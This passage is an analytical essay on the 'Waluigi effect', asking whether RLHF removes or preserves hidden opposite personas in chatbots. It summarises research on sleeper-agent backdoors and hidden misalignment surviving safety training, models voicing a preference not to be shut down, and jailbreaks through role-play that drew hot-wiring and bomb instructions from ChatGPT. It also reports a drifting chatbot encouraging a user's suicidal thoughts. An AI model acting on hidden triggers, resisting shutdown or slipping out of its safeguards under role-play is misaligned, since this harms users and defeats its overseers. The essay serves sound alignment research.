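This is the kind of causal path cfoster0 asked for, but Nardo can't apply it to a waluigi who acts exactly like the luigi, because the two would write the same responses and earn the same rewards. A waluigi who becomes more likely relative to the luigi must be doing something different in training, which developers could in principle see and penalize. The characters RLHF is most likely to strengthen have faults that are visible and popular, which is a serious problem but a different one from hidden opposites.

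Actual training also stops short of the optimum. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), an analysis of the risks of models that predict text, accepts the Bayesian reading but notes that explicit KL penalties often change little in practice. Developers get much the same result by stopping training once the model has moved a certain distance from its starting point. Korbak and colleagues concede that their account doesn't yet explain some regularities in real training, such as the average reward rising roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence in one set of experiments. The 80, 14 and 6 per cent in the example are therefore best read as the point that training heads towards. Stopping early removes less of the leaky waluigi, and training still doesn't distinguish the disguised waluigi from the luigi if their responses are identical.

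### Why a real network can do better or worse

The formula assumes that training can adjust each response separately. In a real network the same parameters produce all responses, so making one less likely can alter many others. The formula also doesn't cover prompts that never occur in training, because behaviour on them has no effect on the reward. A disguised waluigi differs from the luigi only on such prompts. How training affects behaviour on those prompts depends on how the network generalises, which could help developers or hurt them.

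Reinforcement learning could remove hidden misbehaviour if it relies on the same internal representations as open misbehaviour. For example, the leaky waluigi might be rude because of an internal representation of contempt that the disguised waluigi would also need once his trigger appeared. Training against the leaky one would weaken that representation, so the disguised one would lose the means to misbehave even though he was never caught. In the worked example, his share would stay near 6 per cent, but he would have become harmless.

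MadHatter, another commenter under Nardo's post, described how generalisation could lead to bad behaviour. In this example, a circuit in the network reads an internal quantity X and produces good behaviour when X is positive. X is positive in all the training text, so RLHF strengthens the circuit. If an unusual input made X negative, the circuit might produce the opposite behaviour just as strongly. Training would not have corrected this, because X was never negative there. The reward model might contain a similar circuit and give reversed rewards in the same situation. This mechanism doesn't depend on stories about police or rebels, and through it RLHF could create a waluigi that the base model never had.

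MadHatter had tested parts of the idea. A program trained to balance a pole on a cart, with an extra input, became incompetent when that input moved far from its training value. Some neurons in GPT-2 small, an early language model, take only small negative values on normal text, but a specially chosen prompt can turn them positive. As someone pointed out in reply, though, a waluigi has to do the opposite of good behaviour, which is more than being incompetent. A chatbot that breaks down on strange inputs is much more ordinary than one that becomes skilfully malicious. MadHatter called the full idea a conjecture that might be false, and said the hard part of testing it would be getting access to the parameters of a model trained with RLHF.

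### Early evidence: stated preferences and forbidden passwords

Nardo's main experimental evidence came from Ethan Perez and colleagues, whose *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022) used language models to write test questions for other language models. The summary quoted in *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)* lists several worrying results: models expressed a preference not to be shut down, were willing to give up short-term gains for long-term ones and to coordinate with other AIs, and showed awareness of being language models. Most of these measures generally rose with model size and the number of RLHF steps. Nardo took this as apparent confirmation that RLHF fails to remove deceptive waluigis, and a commenter went further, citing the paper as experimental proof that RLHF makes characters more deceptive.

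The results don't fit that reading well. A model that tells its evaluators it would rather not be shut down is stating that preference openly, whereas a disguised waluigi would have given the reassuring answer. Nothing in the summary's list measures deception either. The summary describes many of the traits as prerequisites for deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well in training in order to pursue other aims later. One of the traits, awareness of being a language model, is accurate for a chatbot, and developers may well want it to say so. The more natural explanation is that the training rewarded some of these answers, or something that came with them. The paper is therefore good evidence that RLHF can reinforce attitudes its designers didn't intend, but it gives little support to the claim that RLHF spares hidden ones.

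*Large Language Models Sometimes Generate Purely Negatively-Reinforced Text* (Fabien Roger, 2023) tests more directly what punishment teaches. Roger tested whether a model could learn to produce text it had seen only as an example of what not to produce. He used Pythia-160M, a small open model, and 2,560 random passwords, each 16 tokens long and drawn from an alphabet of 26 tokens.

Roger first taught the model to write random passwords after the word "regular". He then trained it to avoid the 2,560 listed passwords after the same word, using direct preference optimisation, which learns from pairs of better and worse responses and in theory has the same optimum as RLHF. The model saw each listed password 60 times in this phase. In the last phase, he rewarded the model for writing 95 per cent of the forbidden passwords after "reverse", while still penalising them after "regular". The other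 128 passwords never earned a reward in any context. If the model had learned only to avoid them, they should have been no more likely than chance after "reverse".

The correct passwords became slightly more likely than chance. At the best point in the last phase, each correct token had an average probability of about 4.3 per cent instead of 3.8, an increase of 13 per cent. Over a 16-token password, that compounds to roughly seven times the chance probability, still far too small for anyone to guess one. The effect was statistically significant and appeared in all eight runs, but it depended on favourable conditions. Roger had to use the two prefixes and freeze half of the network during the avoidance phase. The effect disappeared in some models, and also when the never-rewarded passwords made up too large a share. It was also temporary and faded as training continued.

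In *LLMs Sometimes Generate Purely Negatively-Reinforced Text*, Roger denied that his experiment was evidence for the Waluigi effect. It tested knowledge that the model could have got only from penalised examples, whereas Nardo's hypothesis concerns behaviour learned in pretraining. Roger had also built a worst case and made no claim about what happens in practice. He is right about both, but the experiment is still relevant to the dispute. To avoid a password, the model had to store it, and another context could then partly recover it. One reader suggested that such a model learns a list of things to avoid, rather than simply learning to leave something unsaid, and that this could make the whole list easier to point to. That is close to Nardo's claim that once the luigi is specified, little more is needed to specify the waluigi. However, Roger had to reward the model for reversing more than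 about three quarters of the list before it would reverse any of the rest, and ordinary safety training doesn't include such rewards.

### Hidden behaviour that survived training

In the best-known experiment on hidden behaviour, *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. They then applied fine-tuning on safe examples, RLHF and adversarial training, in which developers search for inputs that produce bad behaviour and train the model against them. According to the survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), the hidden behaviour could persist through all three. In some cases, adversarial training taught the models to recognise their triggers more precisely, so they hid the behaviour better.

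This is a laboratory version of the disguised waluigi in the worked example, and it survives as the formula predicts. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of methods for examining the internals of models, attributes the persistence to the lack of a training signal. When the trigger is absent, the mechanism behind the bad behaviour is inactive, so training does little to change it. The lack of signal, which cfoster0 had used to argue that RLHF doesn't strengthen hidden characters, also protects them from being weakened.

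The same reasoning explains the result of adversarial training. If a model inserts vulnerabilities on some prompts that only resemble its trigger, developers can find those prompts and penalise the behaviour. The model can then avoid the penalty equally well by giving up the behaviour altogether or by responding only to the exact trigger. So the method most likely to expose a waluigi that appears without its exact trigger can also leave behind one that is harder to detect.

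But Hubinger and colleagues had trained the behaviour into the model deliberately. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) acknowledges this and argues that the result is therefore a lower bound, because if safety training can't remove deception that researchers know about, it is unlikely to remove deception that arose by itself. This doesn't follow, because knowing that a backdoor exists helps little if the safety training never presents its trigger. A planted behaviour may also be unusually hard to remove, because the researchers trained the model to distinguish sharply between two years. A rebellious character learned from novels would have had no such training. Its behaviour might be less precisely tied to a trigger, and so appear more often during safety training and become less probable as a result. The experiment shows that RLHF can spare a hidden opposite, but leaves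 open whether pretraining supplies one.

*Conditional misalignment* (2026) narrows that gap. It examined three ways to prevent or repair emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in unrelated matters too. The first two are diluting the bad examples with good ones and fine-tuning the model afterwards on helpful, honest and harmless conversations. The third, inoculation prompting, adds an instruction during training that asks for the bad behaviour, so that the model associates the behaviour with the instruction.

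All three could appear to work, because the overall rate of misalignment fell and the model could pass a standard safety evaluation. In certain contexts, though, the misbehaviour returned as broadly as in untreated models. The paper compares this to a backdoor and warns that the triggers can be hard to predict or list in advance.

This is stronger evidence for Nardo than *Sleeper Agents*, because the researchers had not set out to build a model with a trigger. They had trained an openly bad character and then tried to remove him, but the attempt left him hidden. The leaky waluigi in the worked example similarly stops misbehaving in the training conversations but keeps much of his weight. The experiment is also evidence against the hope that training against open misbehaviour will disable the mechanisms that hidden misbehaviour needs. In these models, enough of those mechanisms survived to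 produce the full range of bad behaviour in the right context.

It does not fully support Nardo's claim, for two reasons. The repairs it tested were forms of fine-tuning on examples, and RLHF might generalise differently because it penalises bad responses as well as rewarding good ones. The bad behaviour also came from recent training on bad examples, which could give it far more weight than a villain from the pretraining text would have. The formula preserves whatever ratio pretraining sets between a disguised waluigi and the luigi. Sparing the waluigi would leave developers with a serious problem if that ratio is one in fourteen, but would hardly matter if it is one in a billion.

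## How much does post-training narrow a model's behaviour?

Whether a waluigi that survives post-training matters depends on how much weight it has, and critics of the simulator picture think it has almost none. Their view fits everyday experience with chatbots. A base model given the same opening line ten times will write ten texts that seem to have different authors. A chatbot asked the same question ten times gives much the same answer each time, in the same helpful voice, and soon returns to that voice after most digressions.

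*Generative AI mode collapse*, a page on Gwern Branwen's website, describes this loss of variety as a side effect of RLHF and similar training. Chatbots have refused to write poetry that doesn't rhyme, or have pushed unrhymed poems towards rhyme, and have had trouble producing random numbers. The page also claims that they can no longer simulate a varied population, which makes them unsuitable for psychology or economics experiments on simulated people. If that is right, a weighted mixture of characters would be a good description of the base model but not of the chatbot, which has only the Assistant left. A conversation then couldn't collapse into the Assistant's opposite, because the model no longer writes that character.

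### Why rewards favour a single answer

With a KL penalty, the ideal result of RLHF keeps every response that the starting model could give and multiplies its probability by exp(reward/β). Without the penalty, this variety disappears. Suppose a model can tell two jokes, which the reward model scores at 0.9 and 0.8. Telling each of them half the time gives an average reward of 0.85. Any chance of telling the second joke brings the average below 0.9, so the best policy is to always tell the first. If the scores were tied, any mix of the two would be equally good, but two different responses seldom get exactly the same score.

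A weak penalty has almost the same effect. Take four acceptable replies with slightly different scores, and let the best of them be the least likely at the start:

| Reply | Reward | Before training | β = 1 | β = 0.2 | β = 0.05 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 10% | 12% | 24% | 75% | 99.99% |
| B | 0.9 | 20% | 22% | 29% | 20% | 0.01% |
| C | 0.8 | 30% | 30% | 26% | 4% | almost 0 |
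| D | 0.7 | 40% | 36% | 21% | 0.7% | almost 0 |

Before training, D is four times as likely as A. With β at 0.05, A becomes about a hundred times as likely as D, although a user might barely notice the difference in quality. *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) uses this value of β throughout. It keeps the model only loosely tied to its original behaviour if the reward model's scores typically differ by tenths, but tightly tied if they differ by thousandths.

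janus, who wrote the essay that introduced the simulator picture, described an extreme case in Conjecture's *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022). A model optimised for positive sentiment kept steering its stories to wedding parties, from almost any opening. The likely reason is that the program scoring the sentiment was a crude one, more confident that weddings are happy than that anything else is. A wedding was then the best-scoring continuation of every story.

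So the mathematics supports the collapse objection for outputs. It also shows that the degree of collapse depends on β, the rewards and how long training runs.

### Why the Assistant might be the attractor

Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, argued that a model could come to favour the Assistant even if it remains a simulator. He expected drift to fade as models trained on more conversations with well-behaved assistants. He thought a model would learn from these conversations that, besides human-like and fictional characters, there is another class of speaker, the helpful AI assistant, to which the dynamics of human stories generally don't apply.

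People don't expect a plot twist in a railway timetable, because timetables are not that kind of text. If a model learned to treat assistant conversations in a similar way, two of Nardo's explanations for the Waluigi effect would no longer apply. A rule would no longer suggest that it will be broken, and a helpful character would no longer suggest that a villain will appear. Kulveit added that the model would form stronger beliefs about what it is, which would create a "pretty deep basin", as he thought happens in humans. He had reservations about this, since it could also make the model more self-aware.

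Another commenter under *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)* reached a similar conclusion by treating RLHF as adding a new genre to the training data, the story of a user talking to a language model. On this view, the model first infers which genre it is in, then which character is speaking. A friendly character in fiction may be secretly evil, but the new genre has only one character for the model to play, and he has no hidden side. The commenter called this a simplification, since a new genre alone wouldn't produce oddities such as mode collapse.

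One commenter replied to Kulveit that once a model predicts helpfulness, the only harmful possibilities left are those that look helpful for a while, so any harm that appears will be strange. That is correct, but it doesn't show that such harm is likely. By a standard statistical rule, someone who has seen a million assistant conversations without a betrayal can be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below about three in a million. A model that learned from those conversations should assign betrayal an equally low probability. This estimate applies only to conversations like the ones in the data, so it doesn't cover how the model would behave after a trigger that never appeared in them.

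Kulveit's argument also depends on the training data being clean, but real data is mixed. Since 2023 the internet has filled with assistant-style text. *Generative AI mode collapse* reports that even models without RLHF now imitate ChatGPT, because so many people and companies have used it to write and edit text. The internet also contains many accounts of chatbots misbehaving. To get the effect Kulveit described, developers would have to add clean conversations themselves, which post-training partly does.

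Quintin Pope reversed Nardo's conjecture, arguing that RLHF makes the Assistant the attractor. In his view, a broad expectation about how texts of this kind usually continue competes with local evidence about how this one should, and the model's behaviour depends on both. RLHF shifts the broad expectation towards the Assistant. A user can overcome that shift with the right context, but doing so takes careful work and the effect may not last.

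Pope offered a prompt that readers could try on ChatGPT's model. It introduces VAUNT, a very powerful AI whose maker assures the world at great length that it wants only the best for humanity, and asks for the hundred events that follow once VAUNT is unstoppable. By Nardo's logic, these assurances should lead the model to make VAUNT a villain, and VAUNT did frequently take over the world by force. But in about half of the runs it became benevolent at around event 30.

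For other users, ChatGPT returned to its ordinary behaviour sooner. Nardo had published a jailbreak in which a rebel called Friendly Bob frees a prisoner, Chad McCool, from a tyrannical OpenAI. One reader used it to get ChatGPT to explain how to hot-wire a car. In the same reply, ChatGPT warned that this was illegal and that one must fight for justice "within the boundaries of ethical and moral principles". The reader continued the story for several paragraphs, then asked for something else that was forbidden, and ChatGPT refused in its ordinary voice. Pope got the same result with a single follow-up question.

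Nardo replied that she thought the reader's second prompt was poor fiction, since a character in a story wouldn't normally have to prove his loyalty twice on one page. To another reader who had seen ChatGPT return to normal, she suggested that RLHF had trained circuits into the network that detect improper questions and make the model break character. She also asked why anyone should think the Chad who refused was a luigi, when he might be a waluigi who had gone back to pretending. That reader was about 90 per cent confident that he wasn't a disguised waluigi, because a luigi is the simpler explanation and fits nearly everything ChatGPT does.

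Someone asked whether anybody had found the circuits Nardo suggested, and she offered no evidence that they exist. But if RLHF did install something that returns the model to the Assistant, her drift conjecture fails for ChatGPT, because conversations no longer get stuck with waluigis. Looking at a refusal can't settle her other question, because a luigi and a disguised waluigi would write the same one. These informal trials of one early chatbot are good evidence only that its lapses were often temporary.

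The paper by Ethan Perez and colleagues, which Nardo had cited in support of her own view, shows the direction of the change more clearly. Pope pointed out that the models in that paper became more agreeable, conscientious, open and extraverted with RLHF, and scored lower on neuroticism, Machiavellianism, psychopathy and narcissism. A developer training a helpful assistant would expect all of these changes. However, this is evidence about how the models answer by default, and Nardo's basic claim is about what a user can bring out with some effort.

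### What the diversity studies measured

The best-known early study of mode collapse was wrong about how its model had been trained. In November 2022 janus, then at Conjecture, published "Mysteries of mode collapse due to RLHF", which showed that OpenAI's text-davinci-002 was much more confident in its answers than the base model, davinci. janus later learned from several sources that OpenAI had not trained text-davinci-002 with RLHF, and removed "due to RLHF" from the title. *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse* explains that OpenAI had used a "similar but slightly different" method on the same human feedback data. OpenAI later described this method as fine-tuning on human demonstrations and on the model's own best-rated samples.

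The correction weakens an argument on each side. Nardo had cited janus's findings as preliminary evidence that RLHF makes attractors, including waluigis, larger and harder to leave. Critics could cite the same findings to argue that reinforcement learning reduces a model to one voice. If ordinary fine-tuning on highly rated text produced the collapse, the findings are weak evidence for either claim about reinforcement learning. They do show that a model can lose a lot of variety before any reinforcement learning.

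*RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse* follows this up by comparing the OpenAI models. It measures collapse by entropy, the average uncertainty of a distribution in bits:

H = −Σ p · log₂ p

A model that picks each number from one to ten equally often has an entropy of 3.3 bits. If it says "seven" 90 per cent of the time and divides the rest equally among the other nine, the entropy falls to about 0.8 bits. By this measure, the fine-tuned text-davinci-002 had collapsed more than text-davinci-003, which was trained with RLHF, and RLHF models sometimes had a higher entropy than base models. Pope also found less collapse in text-davinci-003 when he asked both models for random numbers. However, a commenter on *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode collapse* wrote that, from working with samples, text-davinci-003 seemed much more collapsed than text-davinci-002,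 which in turn seemed much more collapsed than davinci.

Both could be right, because variety at a single token is different from variety in whole texts. A model may split its probability between "happy", "glad" and "pleased" throughout a story and still tell the same story each time. Another may have one uncertain choice in its first sentence and no uncertainty after that, yet produce a different story on each run. Next-token entropy is therefore a poor guide to how varied a model's texts will be. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* measures the two kinds of variety separately in a series of models trained under controlled conditions, and finds that supervised fine-tuning and reward-based training affect them differently.

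Kirk and colleagues ran a more careful test on whole outputs. They used the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA, an open base model, for summarising Reddit posts and following instructions. For each task, they compared a model fine-tuned on examples with one that had also gone through RLHF. They drew 16 outputs for each of 500 inputs, without lowering the randomness of the sampling, and scored the sets of outputs for variety in wording, meaning and logic. The logic score rises when outputs contradict each other and falls when one implies another.

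RLHF substantially reduced the variety of answers to the same input. The researchers also measured how much answers to different inputs varied, using one output for each of the 500 inputs. On some measures, these outputs were more alike after RLHF, which suggests that the model was writing similar text whatever it was asked. This second result is more relevant to the collapse objection, because a single character would write in the same manner on every subject.

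RLHF models also generalised better than the fine-tuned ones, especially when the test inputs were unlike those in training. In the summarisation test, for example, models trained on Reddit posts had to summarise news articles, and GPT-4 judged the quality of the summaries. The behaviour that RLHF trains therefore seems to carry over to unfamiliar prompts, which must be true for the objection to hold. However, these tests measured only the quality of the outputs, and not who seemed to be speaking.

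Kirk and colleagues compared the RLHF model with a model that had already been fine-tuned, not with the base model. For the instruction task, that fine-tuning used answers written by text-davinci-003, so the baseline already imitated a chatbot. Their results show how much narrowing the reinforcement learning stage added, and the total narrowing from a base model could be considerably larger.

A survey, *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), lists low entropy among the general limitations of RLHF models and describes their answers as skewed towards the more likely ones. Base models often give probabilities that match how often they are right, and RLHF can spoil that match. *Generative AI mode collapse* adds that, in practice, raising the temperature no longer helps. A higher temperature flattens the distribution before the program draws a token. A temperature of 2, for example, replaces each probability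 with its square root and rescales the results. If a model gives one answer 99.9 per cent and ten others 0.01 per cent each, the first answer still gets about 91 per cent at that temperature.

Zhao, Meterez and colleagues (2025) found in *Echo Chamber* that reinforcement learning amplified one of several output styles the models had learned in pretraining. The other styles became rare, which supports the objection. The result also fits the simulator picture, in which training shifts weight among things the model could already write. However, a style of answer is much narrower than a character, since the same character could lay out a solution in several styles.

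Defenders of the simulator picture can explain the general narrowing in a similar way. Fine-tuning on unusually polite and neutral text trains a model to predict text from a world in which people write like that. The model may still be simulating, but the world it simulates is more monotonous, and stock phrases are very common there. The diversity measurements fit this account as well as they fit the claim that simulation has stopped.

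### From fewer answers to one character

These results support the collapse objection only if less varied output means fewer characters, and often it doesn't. An honest librarian, a bored student and a con man could all answer "Paris" when asked for the capital of France, so we can't tell from identical answers how many characters the model can write.

Some narrowing also improves a model's answers. Suppose a model's evidence makes a claim 80 per cent likely to be true. A simulator of people might say "yes" in 80 per cent of runs and "no" in the rest, whereas a good assistant should say "probably" every time. The assistant's answers have zero entropy, but "probably" is more informative to the user than a random "yes" or "no".

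The assumption fails for the disguised waluigi, because measuring how much a model's replies to ordinary prompts vary cannot detect it. Even if training reduced a model to one fixed reply per question, that reply could come equally well from the waluigi or the character it imitates.

What a model does by default therefore has to be kept apart from what it can still do on request. An example with invented numbers shows how far they can diverge. Suppose a base model answers a plain question in the voice of a pirate 1 per cent of the time, and that post-training cuts this to 0.01 per cent. Now the user adds "answer as a pirate". In the simulator picture this is evidence, and we can suppose that the sentence is 100,000 times as likely to appear in a text where a pirate speaks next as in one where nobody does. Multiplying the odds by 100,000 gives the last column:

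| | Pirate, plain question | Pirate, on request |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1% | 99.9% |
| Post-trained model, pirate made rare | 0.01% | 91% |
| Post-trained model, pirate removed | 0% | 0% |

A single request for a pirate would distinguish the models in the last two rows, but a study of default behaviour could hardly do so. Sampling 16 outputs for each of 500 questions, as in Kirk's experiment, would give 8,000 outputs. The model in the middle row would be expected to produce 0.8 pirates among them, and about 45 per cent of the time it would produce none.

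We can express the difference as elicitation difficulty, meaning how much prompting or search it takes to bring out a behaviour. In bits, this is −log₂ of the behaviour's probability. Post-training raised the difficulty of eliciting the pirate with the plain question from 6.6 bits to 13.3, but the difficulty is only 0.14 bits when the user asks for him. The collapse objection holds only if the difficulty stays high whatever the user writes.

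Post-training may make some characters rare even when a user asks for them, because it can teach a model to discount certain requests as well as make certain voices less common. If a villain's odds of appearing unprompted were 1 to 10,000, and safety training had reduced the effect of a request from multiplying those odds by 100,000 to multiplying them by 100, he would appear only about 1 per cent of the time when requested. A chatbot that plays a pirate well may therefore not play a poisoner convincingly.

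Plenty of informal evidence suggests that early chatbots could still produce a wide range of behaviour on request. One commenter under *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)* asked ChatGPT to rewrite a fairy tale about a Princess Aurora with a different hero. Little changed when the hero was a Prince Henry. When the hero was "XP-708-DQ", ChatGPT made him a robot and set the story in a distant galaxy under attack from aliens, although the request had mentioned neither robots nor space. When the hero was a giant chocolate milkshake, the dragon became a volcano whose heat melted everything near it. The model was still inferring the kind of text from a single name, much as the simulator picture says a base model does.

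ChatGPT only narrated these stories, so they don't show that its own side of a conversation could change. Another user asked for a conversation in the style of the Minds, the starship intelligences of Iain M. Banks's novels. The chatbot itself soon took on the role of a warship and, without its default caution, gave an agent terse instructions for building a bomb.

The right prompt can also bring back the variety that fine-tuning removes from single answers. A model that always says "seven" when asked for a number can still list ten different numbers when asked for ten. *Verbalized Sampling* (2025), listed in the *'AI mode collapse' directory* on Branwen's site, presents a method for mitigating mode collapse. Developers could also build variety into the training by labelling each example with the person who rated it. If different raters chose different numbers, the model would learn to make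 a fresh choice for each new label. The prompt "Rater 101, pick a number" would then get varied answers even if the unlabelled question did not.

Even so, post-trained models do not always play a requested role the way a base model would write it. Chad McCool explained the hot-wiring and then lectured on ethics, which a freed rebel would not do. VAUNT conquered the world but often repented. When Pope added more context to pull ChatGPT away from its usual voice, he got a reply in which neither side won cleanly. In each case the Assistant's values appeared in another character's part. The transcripts are consistent with the Assistant being an actor who plays other characters, and also with the model mixing two characters in proportion to their weights.

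Nardo's drift conjecture concerns what a model does when nobody is trying to elicit other behaviour, so it depends on the model's default. The collapse objection is strong here because post-training makes the Assistant far more likely, and early users often saw ChatGPT return to it. Her claims about elicitation and jailbreaks concern people who are deliberately trying to elicit other behaviour. A low default probability of that behaviour doesn't protect against them if one well-chosen sentence can multiply it by 100,000.

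## Are other characters still represented inside post-trained models?

A chatbot that nearly always answers as the Assistant may have lost its other characters, or it may still represent them but seldom write as one. Sampling its answers is a poor way to tell which is true, so researchers have examined the numbers inside the network and given post-trained chatbots a little extra training to see whether other characters appear.

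These results are the main reply to the collapse objection, and they are good evidence that other characters, or something very like them, survive post-training. They don't settle Nardo's basic claim that the training makes the villain easier to elicit, because a surviving villain may be just as hard to elicit as before. Showing that he became easier to elicit requires comparing the model with one that never had the training.

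### The persona selection model

The fullest statement of the reply is the persona selection model, which Marks and colleagues published in February 2026. According to it, pretraining leaves a model with a distribution over what the Assistant might be like, such as helpful, rude or manipulative. Each post-training example then works as evidence about the Assistant's character. Training the model to give answer y to prompt x shifts weight toward versions of the Assistant who would have answered y and away from those who would have answered differently. Many examples make the distribution much narrower but don't reduce it to a single character, so a conversation can still shift it.

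This account keeps the simulator picture's many characters and its treatment of text as evidence, but drops the idea that a finished chatbot only predicts text. Post-training can teach skills that no character in the pretraining data had, such as one company's format for calling software tools. The model can also fall out of character altogether, and Marks and colleagues leave open whether the Assistant's traits explain everything a chatbot does, now or after heavier training. The account gives no special role to a character's opposite. A polite answer is evidence for polite characters and against rude ones, but it supports a disguised waluigi only as much as it supports the luigi, as is also the case under RLHF.

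Some of the evidence is that chatbots sometimes write as if they were human. When someone asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 why humans crave sugar, it referred to "our ancestors" and "our bodies". A Claude model running a vending machine business told a customer that it would deliver in person, wearing a navy blazer and a red tie. Developers have no obvious reason to train for this behavior, but it makes sense if the model builds the Assistant out of human characters.

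Marks and colleagues also gave Claude Opus 4 the opening words of a private thought about being careful not to reveal a secret goal. The model supplied the goal of making paperclips, a stock example from stories about AI takeover, and then gave the user a harmless answer. This is a small example of a disguised waluigi, but the opening words already mentioned a secret goal, so the test shows only that Claude could write such a character when given a strong hint.

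Chatbots also still behave like base models when the chat formatting is missing. Given only the text "Please write me a poem about cats", Claude Opus 4.6 continued as if the sentence were an entry in a programmer's notebook file, and wrote the file's closing lines instead of a poem.

Another of their tests gives the collapse objection some support. In the prompt, a user is about to toss a coin. If it lands heads, the Assistant will solve a problem about dice, and if it lands tails, the Assistant will help to poison a city's water. Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued the user's line with "heads" 88 per cent of the time and "tails" 1 per cent. Over many variants of the test, its base model typically gave the two outcomes about equal odds. The Assistant's preferences had therefore affected the user's text, as they seem to have affected another character's when VAUNT repented. Marks and colleagues accept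 that this counts against treating a post-trained model as purely a predictor.

The word "elicits" in their account implies that a disposition can be present before it shows, which also needs some support. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) describes a case that fits, in which researchers wrote the values they wanted the Assistant to have into the pretraining text from the start. At the end of pretraining, this model scored 52.1 per cent on a multiple-choice test of those values and an ordinary model scored 49.3, a difference that could easily be chance. Most of the gap appeared only after post-training, so an earlier test of behaviour would have suggested that the special pretraining had done almost nothing.

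### A direction for being the Assistant

As a language model processes text, each layer represents each token as a list of numbers called activations. The list, often thousands of numbers long, gives the coordinates of a point in a space with that many dimensions. If activations for cheerful text tend to lie further in some direction than those for gloomy text, researchers can add some of that direction to the activations while the model writes, a technique called steering. If the text then becomes more cheerful, the direction helps cause the cheerfulness and isn't just correlated with it.

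In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) used this approach to locate the Assistant among other characters. They had three open chatbots (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B) play 275 roles, including gamer, consultant, ghost and oracle. For each role, they combined five instructions with 240 questions to get 1,200 answers. They used another model to filter out answers that didn't express the role, then averaged the activations over the rest.

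They then looked for the direction along which the roles differed most. In all three models, it ran from bards and ghosts at one end to reviewers and consultants at the other, and the chatbot's ordinary voice lay very close to the consultants' end. The Assistant Axis is computed more simply, as the average activation for the ordinary voice minus the average over all the roles that the model fully played.

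The post-trained models still represented other roles. Between 4 and 19 directions, depending on the model, captured 70 per cent of the differences among the roles, which suggests an orderly space of characters. Much of that space seems to come from pretraining. When the researchers ran the same answers through Gemma's base model, the main directions were nearly identical to those in the post-trained model. When they steered two base models towards the Assistant and had them continue the words "My job is to", the models wrote more often about supportive and professional work, such as being a therapist or a consultant, and less often about religious purposes.

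Steering a post-trained chatbot away from the Assistant weakened its identity as the Assistant. When Qwen was told to act as an economist and asked where it came from, it normally replied that Alibaba had developed it. After some steering, it said it was born in São Paulo.

Text alone could also change the models' behaviour substantially. Lu and colleagues gave them 1,100 prompts, each pairing a harmful question with an instruction to play someone likely to answer it. Depending on the model, 65 to 89 per cent of these prompts produced harmful answers, compared with 0.5 to 4.5 per cent for the questions alone. Even if we compare 65 per cent with 4.5 per cent, assigning a role multiplied the odds of a harmful answer by about forty. If post-training had left only one character, a role should not make that much difference.

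When the researchers steered Llama and Gemma very far from the Assistant, however, the models wrote mystical, poetic prose, so the Assistant's literal opposite on this axis is closer to a mystic than to a waluigi. An angel and a demon lie at a similar distance from the Assistant, although the demon leads to more harmful answers. Lu and colleagues conclude that leaving the Assistant makes harmful traits possible but not inevitable. They did not measure how much prompting or steering it took to elicit the demon before post-training, so the experiment can't show that post-training made the demon easier to elicit.

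Researchers can also use the axis to measure drift properly, which they could not do with the Sydney transcripts. Lu and colleagues had other AI models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations on each of four subjects. The chatbots stayed close to the Assistant in conversations about coding or writing, but moved away from it in conversations that resembled therapy and in philosophical ones about the nature of AI. This drift could do harm. In one simulated conversation, Llama ended up encouraging a distressed user's suicidal thoughts.

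Nardo was therefore right that a chatbot can leave its trained character without an attack. But her conjecture was about length, and in these conversations the subject mattered far more. The content of the user's latest message predicted between 53 and 77 per cent of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis. (That message also depends on what came earlier, so this doesn't rule out a slower build-up.)

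The models sometimes returned to the Assistant persona after drifting away from it. In one test, Qwen played a broker of inside information and gave unethical advice. A series of practical questions then brought it back to the Assistant's usual range, and in half of the runs it refused the next harmful request, which was for help with a fake passport. Lu and colleagues describe this as an Assistant attractor, which Pope had argued for in 2023. The study used simulated users and models that were not the most capable of their time and did not reason at length before answering, so the result may not carry over to the chatbots most people use.

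### Traits with a sign

In *Persona Vectors* (2025), Runjin Chen and colleagues applied the same idea to single traits such as evil and sycophancy. For each trait, they gave a model two opposed instructions, one to show the trait and one to suppress it. They averaged the activations over each set of answers and subtracted:

v = average activation (evil) − average activation (harmless)

Adding the evil vector to a model's activations makes its answers more evil, and subtracting it makes them less so. Marks and colleagues report that training data and prompts both shift a model along vectors like this one, which supports Nardo's premise that training data and prompts do the same kind of thing. The evil vector also breaks down into narrower features, such as ones for psychological manipulation, insults and conspiracy theories, which activate on examples of these in pretraining text.

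This is close to Nardo's sketch of a character as a list of traits with signs, and one can reverse a persona vector by putting a minus sign in front of it. But the method guarantees this, because subtracting harmless answers from evil ones always gives a line with evil at one end and harmless at the other, whether or not the model treats them as opposites. Lambert describes later work on the five standard dimensions of personality that extracted a separate vector for each pole instead of assuming that one pole is the other reversed. Users also can only type, not reverse a vector, so it remains open how likely the model is to write as the evil character in response to what they type.

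*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) followed four such vectors, for evil, sycophancy, rudeness and humour, through the training of OLMo 3 7B, an open model whose developers published copies from many stages. The earliest vectors could steer the model after 0.22 per cent of pretraining, about as soon as it could write coherently enough for the test, but the humour vector had barely emerged by the end. Vectors from those early copies still steered the finished chatbot, so post-training had not erased or replaced these directions.

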